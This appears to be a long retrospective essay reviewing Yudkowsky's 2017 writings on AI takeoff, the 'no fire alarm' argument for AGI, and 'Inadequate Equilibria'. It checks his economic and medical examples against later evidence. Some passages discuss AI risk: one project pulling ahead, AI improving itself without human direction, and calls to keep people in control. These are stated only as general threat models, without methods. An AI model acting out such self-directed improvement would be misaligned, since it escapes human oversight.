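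Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat humans at something, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and the difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would come from broad systems, such as the human brain, not from a program that plays one game.

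That was a reasonable reply in 2017, and it identified the right test. One reader who leaned toward Hanson wrote that they would change their mind if AI systems grew steadily more capable without growing more complex. Hanson's view has since done badly on this point. After OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied to them too, because a very simple design with a lot of computing power was beating specialized programs at their own tasks.

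The prediction that takeoff would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of the others, has done no better. Simple general methods have so far spread to everyone who could afford the computers, and the lead now changes hands within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set eight days earlier. A larger gap could still open, because the leading companies hold stronger models that they have not released, and AI does a growing share of their research.

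### The case for acting without an alarm

In October 2017, a few days before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay addressed people who thought AGI was too far off to work on and proposed starting once it was clearly coming.

The essay opens with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real subjects shared the room, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98 percent of groups.

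Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people who look calm. A fire alarm solves this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

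He then argued that AGI would have no such alarm. Even inventors often can't tell how close they are to succeeding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one himself. People outside the leading project know even less, and the date AGI arrives depends on what the best-informed people know.

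Experts also judge how far off an advance is by how hard their own work feels. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them, called the idea of getting useful energy from them "moonshine". But tools improve, and Yudkowsky estimated that in machine learning one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do five years earlier. People at the frontier don't notice this because they have moved on to harder problems.

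His best evidence came from a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had not been using any model of future progress when they said AGI was far away, since anyone with a model that rules things out for decades should be able to name something it rules out for the next two years.

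He found a similar result in a survey of 352 researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every *task* and gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years.

Leading scientists had in effect said they would be convinced if they saw how to build AGI with current tools, found their own work easy, or talked to an AI that seemed really smart. Yudkowsky thought these things would happen only when AGI was more or less finished. Until then there might be warning signs, like smoke before a fire, and he thought AlphaGo could be one, but people would always be able to argue about them.

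He also did not expect people who put things off to do better after a warning. When MIRI was short of money, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, and to publish it, if only on Facebook.

He ended with a test for people who felt too uncertain to act. He asked them to imagine that they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth agreed and thought it right to act on that estimate. If they would then feel quite different about acting, their hesitation was about other people rather than the date. He wrote that agreement probably wouldn't come in time, so they could either act while it still felt uncertain or wait until it was too late to help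 much.

### Objections

The fullest criticism is Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace, who led the survey that Yudkowsky cited, doubted that alarms work as he described even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people who sat with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspected that alarms mostly help by waking people up, or because some authority has ordered everyone to leave.

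Yudkowsky could reply that this makes matters worse. If people ignore even a siren, they will hardly respond to a research paper about Go.

More importantly, Grace argued that people deal with many dangers without any alarm. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, after a few people raised the problem and others gradually joined them. Similarly, when there might be a fire, one person asks whether anybody smells smoke, another gets up to look, and concern grows or fades from there. On this view, people should follow the evidence, allow for their bias toward looking calm, and make it easier for others to speak, but they shouldn't run out of the building just because no siren will ever sound. Grace added that people build alarms, so those who want one for AI could agree in advance on a measurable threshold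 and on what to do when a system crosses it.

One reader answered that there is little evidence of people coordinating well *before* a disaster, and gave the response to COVID-19 as an example. I would add that the ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, while superhuman AI has none. Still, Grace seems right that concern can build gradually, which the essay largely ignores.

The experiment is also less clear than Yudkowsky's account of it. Subjects who stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking silly. Two of them thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure when they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted. The subjects who stayed in the room may have been hiding their fear even from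 themselves. But if people in a group take each other's calm as evidence that there is no danger, then better evidence can get them to act without anyone's permission.

A more basic problem is that the essay's argument would have applied equally well in 1967. If AGI looks decades away whether or not it is, then how far away it looks doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Yudkowsky's examples don't solve this, because he picked cases in which success came early, and he granted that many people who say "fifty years" turn out to be right. His best answer is that thinking about the problem for two hours is a small commitment. That justifies the two hours, but a career or a large research budget needs a separate argument.

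### The hard tasks, nine years on

The Winograd prediction narrowly held. The best programs scored about 70 percent in early 2019, when the two years were up or nearly so, and about 90 percent later that year. Unloading a dishwasher has taken longer. Companies have demonstrated robots that do it on their own, but these demonstrations are still some way short of a machine that can cope with any kitchen. Both panelists were therefore right about the two-year period. The silence in the room is still good evidence that the others had no answer ready.

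Yudkowsky also imagined skeptics saying, shortly before AGI, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation with a human. AI now does both. In November 2026 three computer scientists posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this on his blog and said that such use of AI had become standard.

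People have long proposed achievements like these as alarms. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count as an alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but no such agreement emerged.

### Has an alarm sounded?

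The strongest candidate for a fire alarm is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It let ordinary people talk to a capable AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent that December to 52 percent the following summer. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

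This went against Yudkowsky's prediction that prestigious heads of AI laboratories would keep writing articles against such fears until the end. Some did, notably Yann LeCun at Meta, but after May 2023 people could worry in public without having to feel foolish.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must stay in control. The White House said in December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

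But an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to produce agreement that it is time to act, and no such agreement exists. No leading laboratory paused in 2023. The American commitments are voluntary, and a bill to ban superintelligent AI has not become law. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI that November, and a main topic was Europe's plans for large new computing centers.

Forecasters did not converge in time either. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Yudkowsky had allowed that forecasts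 might work over a year or two, but most people's forecasts were wrong even over that period. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, which fits his claim that the people closest to the work see the most.

His forecast that there would be no clear alarm has therefore held up, though his explanation for why people don't act has done less well. Embarrassment can explain why researchers kept quiet in 2017, but not why companies kept building more powerful systems after their leaders had publicly signed a warning about extinction. Competition explains this better, since a company that stops alone falls behind the others.

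## Inadequate Equilibria

Yudkowsky released the short book *Inadequate Equilibria* on 16 November 2017, after posting its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, on LessWrong in late October. The book is about how to tell when your own judgment beats the experts'. People who act on AI before everyone agrees, as the fire alarm essay recommends, need some way to do this.

*Inadequate Equilibria* is about when a person should expect to do something unusually well. Someone might wonder whether their doctor could know less about a diet than bloggers do, or whether any good startup ideas are left. Yudkowsky's own case was AI alignment, which hardly any academics worked on before 2015, and the question was whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do.

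Yudkowsky's answer was to look at incentives. If many capable people would profit from finding and fixing a mistake, they have probably done it already. If nobody would, the mistake can last for decades, and an amateur may be able to see it.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

A price is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way it will move on average, though it may still jump. Suppose a stock has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and otherwise stays put. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you can't expect to gain by buying it or by betting against it. Yudkowsky thinks humanity estimates the short-term relative prices of large companies' stocks at least as well as it estimates anything else. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in these prices, and anyone who trades on an error corrects it.

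Housing markets are different because houses can't be sold short, which would mean borrowing a house, selling it and buying it back later for less. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 buyers, who wrongly believe that prices can only rise, bid for 10,000 houses until half of them give up. Many fund managers may know that the local oil business is about to collapse, but they can't profit from the coming fall in house prices, so they never push prices down. The prices are therefore inefficient but *inexploitable*. A buyer in that town should worry about overpaying and shouldn't expect to find a bargain, because an underpriced house would sell at once.

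Fees can also keep a gap between two markets' prices open by making it not worth anyone's time to close. In 2016, for example, one betting site gave Hillary Clinton a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency while another gave her 80 percent. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheaper bets, but after fees, taxes and a limit of $850, he could expect to make only about $30.

Adequacy is about whether people have taken the obvious opportunities to do good. Medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no known way of doing so goes unused. Suppose researchers want citations and the people who fund them want prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither will stay undone. If the funders wanted to save lives instead, one altruistic researcher could take the project to them. But when both groups have the wrong motive, an altruist in either group can't find a partner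 in the other.

Such a system is inadequate at saving lives, but an outsider still can't easily win its grants or fame, because everyone inside is already competing hard for them. However, the outsider can sometimes solve the problem at home, where nobody else was competing.

Yudkowsky believes that failures like this are common, and calls the general condition *civilizational inadequacy*. On this view, nobody should be surprised if a major central bank makes a mistake that costs trillions of dollars, even after famous economists have pointed it out. One LessWrong reader objected that every civilization looks inadequate next to an imaginary smarter one, so the term means little until somebody names a standard. This objection applies to the broad slogan but not to the definition for lives and dollars.

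### Why nobody fixes it

Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups, which he admits are somewhat arbitrary. In one group, the people who make the decisions often don't bear the consequences. The governors of the Bank of Japan get no bonus if the economy grows by an extra trillion dollars. A scientist who carefully repeats someone else's experiment gets much less credit than the person who ran it first.

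Another problem is that people who know something may have no credible way to pass it on. The standard example is a used car. The seller knows that it runs well and is worth $10,000, but the buyer can't check and offers only $8,000. Owners of good cars then leave the market, the average car gets worse, and buyers offer even less. Yudkowsky thinks public outrage works in a similar way. So many people demand attention for so many causes that someone who knows why babies are dying sounds like everybody else.

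Yudkowsky focuses most on bad equilibria that nobody can escape by acting alone. Suppose ten researchers publish in an old journal, which is worth 5 to each of them. A new journal would be worth 8 to each researcher who joined if at least six did, but only 1 if fewer did. If all ten moved, their total would rise from 50 to 80. But a researcher who moves alone drops from 5 to 1, and even five who move together get only 1 each, so everyone stays.

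Each of them would need to be fairly confident that enough of the others would move too. If *p* is the probability that at least five colleagues also move, then moving is worth 8*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 5 only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A researcher who thinks each of the nine others has an independent 50 percent chance of moving gets *p* = 50 percent and should stay, even though all ten would prefer the new journal.

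The researchers can solve the problem by each signing a pledge to move that takes effect only if at least six people sign. Signing is safe because everybody keeps their 5 if too few sign. Yudkowsky mentions cases in which a journal's whole editorial board resigned and started a new one, but notes that scientists have no established way to organize this. He sees the same trap in websites that need both buyers and sellers. Arbital, which had readers but few writers, was in a similar position. He also sees it in startup funding, where an early investor who doesn't care about a founder's hair color may still reject blonds if later investors seem to prefer redheads, because the company will need money from those later investors too.

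Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog *Slate Star Codex*, called it a work of theodicy, the branch of theology concerned with why a good God allows evil. The book's puzzle is why a world of people pursuing their own interests, which economists expect to work out fairly well, contains so much that nobody wants. This description fits the first half well, which is mostly standard economics, as Yudkowsky himself says, but the second half is more disputed.

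### Modest epistemology

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely trust one's own judgment over that of experts or the average person. The programmer Hal Finney held an extreme version, taking humanity's average opinion as his default on most issues and departing from it only for very good reasons. Another version is based on symmetry. If you think someone's standards of reasoning must be poor because they disagree with you, they can conclude the same about you.

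There is a good mathematical case for modesty. If 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of only 1. Even if you are one of the hundred and twice as accurate as the others, you should give your own estimate only about 4 percent of the weight. In a related result, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start with the same prior beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

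Gregory Lewis made the philosophical case for modesty in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the first chapter. He argued that people should keep two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also gives proper weight to everyone else's. They can investigate and argue for the first, but they should act on the second. This answers the common objection that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything.

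Yudkowsky's best reply is that people's errors may not be independent. If all 100 people share an error of 8 in the same direction, their average is still off by about 8. People who face the same incentives are likely to share errors, and his analysis of incentives is a way to guess where. He also argued that people can't avoid using their own judgment, because they need it to choose whom to defer to. For example, most people believe in God, so a modest atheist who defers to philosophers or scientists instead has already made a controversial choice.

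Yudkowsky also thought that many people who sound modest are really afraid of failing in public, or resent anyone who tries something above their apparent rank. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address Lewis's or Aumann's arguments.

Lewis's version can accommodate much of this. A modest person can ask what economists in general think of a central bank instead of deferring to its officials. The remaining disagreement is about how often someone who has studied a question for a few weeks can identify an error that the wider field shares. This is hard to settle by argument, so the book's examples matter.

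### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky had already set out the economics in *Frequently Asked Questions for Central Banks Undershooting Their Inflation Target*, a comic dialogue he wrote on social media in February 2016 and reposted on LessWrong in October 2017. In it, an imaginary central bank complains that it keeps missing its 2 percent inflation target and that printing five dollars had no effect, and Yudkowsky tells it to print more.

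Yudkowsky proposes that when inflation falls short of the central bank's target, the bank should make up the difference the next year. Suppose a donut costs $1.00 and the bank wants prices to rise by 2 percent a year, so that the donut costs $1.04 after two years and $1.22 after ten. In the first year, prices rise by only 1 percent. If the bank then aims for 2 percent again, it has lowered its ten-year target to $1.21, and if prices keep rising by only 1 percent a year, the donut will cost $1.10. People who expect that will hold on to their money, which pushes prices down further. Yudkowsky wants the bank to aim for about 3 percent in the second year instead. He thinks it would be even better to target total spending in the economy, making up shortfalls from 5 percent growth a year, and to use market forecasts rather than the bank's own experts to decide how much money to create.

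The economist Scott Sumner (Econlib, 2017) called the dialogue "probably the best single introduction to the market monetarist way of thinking". Sumner is a leading market monetarist, and Yudkowsky had learned the theory partly from his blog, so his praise shows that Yudkowsky understood the theory but not that the theory is correct. A LessWrong commenter objected that people who sell bonds to a central bank mostly buy other assets, so the new money raises stock prices long before it reaches shops. Yudkowsky again replied that the bank should create more money, or mail every citizen a check if necessary.

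In August 2020 the US Federal Reserve adopted a cautious form of the idea, promising to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a while after it had been too low. Inflation then reached 9 percent in 2022, partly because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and the Fed dropped the policy in 2025. Yudkowsky's rule works in both directions, so it would have required the Fed to tighten once prices rose above the path.

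In the book, Japan is his main evidence that an amateur can know better than an institution. He had written in a draft paper that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money. A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could claim to know this. Less than a month later the bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. According to *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Japan's real output had been falling, but "immediately after" the change it grew by 2.3 percent.

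Matthew Barnett checked this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend. The official figures, since revised, support this. Real GDP grew by about 4 percent in 2010, not at all in 2011, the year of the earthquake and tsunami, and by 1.4 percent in 2012. In 2014, when the government raised the sales tax, it grew by only 0.3 percent. Growth averaged about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, slightly less than from 2003 to 2007.

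Sumner answered that the new policy probably did help. Spending grew faster, unemployment fell below its level in the previous boom, and growth held up even though Japan's working-age population was shrinking. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year, so one extra percentage point of growth every year would have added up to a trillion dollars after about six years, and the figures show no sign of that extra point.

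Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that Japan's inflation didn't rise to 2 percent and stay there until 2022, so the bank may never have created as much money as he wanted. If so, nobody has tested his claim about the trillions, and he was wrong to present it as confirmed. He still looks right that the bank should have printed more, and Barnett agrees.

The Bank of Japan case wouldn't settle the argument about modesty even if the data had supported Yudkowsky. Nobel laureates and Ben Bernanke had criticized the bank, and Japanese governments had pressed it to change, so a modest person who deferred to economists could have reached the same view, as Yudkowsky more or less concedes. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson sensibly argued that a blogger might well be right about the Bank of Japan, since insiders who agreed would find it hard to act, but not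 about the price of IBM stock. He also assumed that the blogger had been right, which was a common impression until Barnett looked up the data.

### Light and winter depression

The second example concerns Yudkowsky's wife, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. A standard lightbox hadn't helped, but a trip to sunny Chile had. Yudkowsky looked for studies of much brighter light, found none, and put up 130 LED bulbs at home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she used fewer lights. He wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases.

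Others had thought of it before him. Readers pointed to a blogger who had already tried very bright lights, and one reader recalled suggesting them on LessWrong five years earlier, in a thread where Yudkowsky had commented. The same reader offered a plausible history. Early researchers got good results with two hours of moderately bright light, then found that half an hour at 10,000 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface) worked as well. Companies began selling light boxes that met that standard and helped with the studies, and after that nobody had much reason to try anything brighter.

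Julia Sandkühler and colleagues later ran the missing experiment, randomly assigning 62 people with the disorder to one of two four-week treatments. One group spent at least six hours a day at home in a very bright room, with lamps giving about 100,000 lumens. The other spent half an hour a day at a standard lightbox. Both groups improved considerably, and by about the same amount. Within the bright-room group, people who got more light tended to improve more, but this finding was exploratory.

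The idea was reasonable and the research gap was real, but the trial found no advantage over the usual treatment. It also didn't test Yudkowsky's claim, which was about people lightboxes hadn't helped. For them, the evidence is still mainly anecdotes like his. Buying the bulbs was a good decision anyway, since they cost $600 and a failure would have done little harm. The purchase is therefore a weak argument against modesty, because someone who gave the idea only a 10 percent chance of working might have bought them too.

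### Intravenous food for infants

Some babies are born with intestines too short to digest food, and hospitals feed them through a vein. For decades the fat in American formulas came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. Yudkowsky blamed the oil's mix of fatty acids, which has too much omega-6 and too little of the omega-3 that infants need. He quoted a study in which 4 of 42 babies given fish oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 18 of 49 given soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could supply the fish oil formula. He used this case to show several failures at once: nobody is rewarded for running a large trial, doctors might never hear of the results, and regulators lose little when they delay.

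The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish oil product, Omegaven, in July 2018, eight months after the book came out. The approval covers children who already have liver damage from intravenous feeding. The agency relied on studies that compared 82 treated children with 41 earlier patients who had received soybean oil. The study Yudkowsky quoted also used earlier patients for comparison, and those patients had often received larger doses of fat, so the dose may explain part of the difference. Doctors in Boston randomly gave 19 newborns one oil or the other at the same low dose, but stopped the trial early because too few babies in either group developed liver disease. According to the product's label, nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease or that the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 makes it work.

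Yudkowsky was right that the treatment deserved wider use and that approval was slow, since doctors in Boston had begun using it in 2004. He was too confident about the biology. He was also too pessimistic about the system, which approved the treatment without the large trial he thought it would require and never get. Something similar had already happened with his previous favorite example, infections from tubes in patients' large veins. When he looked it up again in 2015, hospitals had started following a simple hygiene checklist and infections had fallen by 43 percent, so he had to find a new example.

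Specialists at a famous hospital found the problem with soybean oil. Yudkowsky had read about it in a popular diet book and picked the right side.

### Who should trust their own judgment?

Yudkowsky tells readers they can hope to do three things. They may improve on civilization's knowledge at most once or twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, they may combine existing unorthodox ideas into something better than the standard advice, for their own use. Most modestly, they can often tell which side is right when experts disagree. Robin Hanson pointed out in his review that few people would dispute the first claim and that the third matters most in daily life, but that most of the book defends the second. Of the book's main examples, only the light bulbs illustrate the second claim.

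One worry about *Inadequate Equilibria* is that it will encourage cranks, who already have theories about why the experts are corrupt and will find more in the book. Yudkowsky saw this risk himself. He warned that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can invent a reason why almost any institution must be failing, and he told readers not to decide that a system is broken just because they have found one thing to mock.

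Yudkowsky's remedy is to bet, run small experiments and track the results. An overconfident person will lose bets, and can then lower their confidence by the right amount instead of doubting everything equally. Yudkowsky reports that he had endorsed a theory of obesity he now thought badly wrong, and that John had won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

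This is good advice, but many important opinions are never scored. One LessWrong reader imagined a person with 50 ideas for government policy. The government adopts 10 and 8 work, which looks impressive, but it may have ignored 30 others because any expert could see they were foolish. Yudkowsky made the same point about Japan, where the government had acted on one of his most conventional opinions.

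People also judge their own work generously. Yudkowsky counted Japan as a success because he compared one year's growth with a decline that hadn't happened, and Barnett didn't publish the correction until more than five years later. John had a reason to check because he had money at stake.
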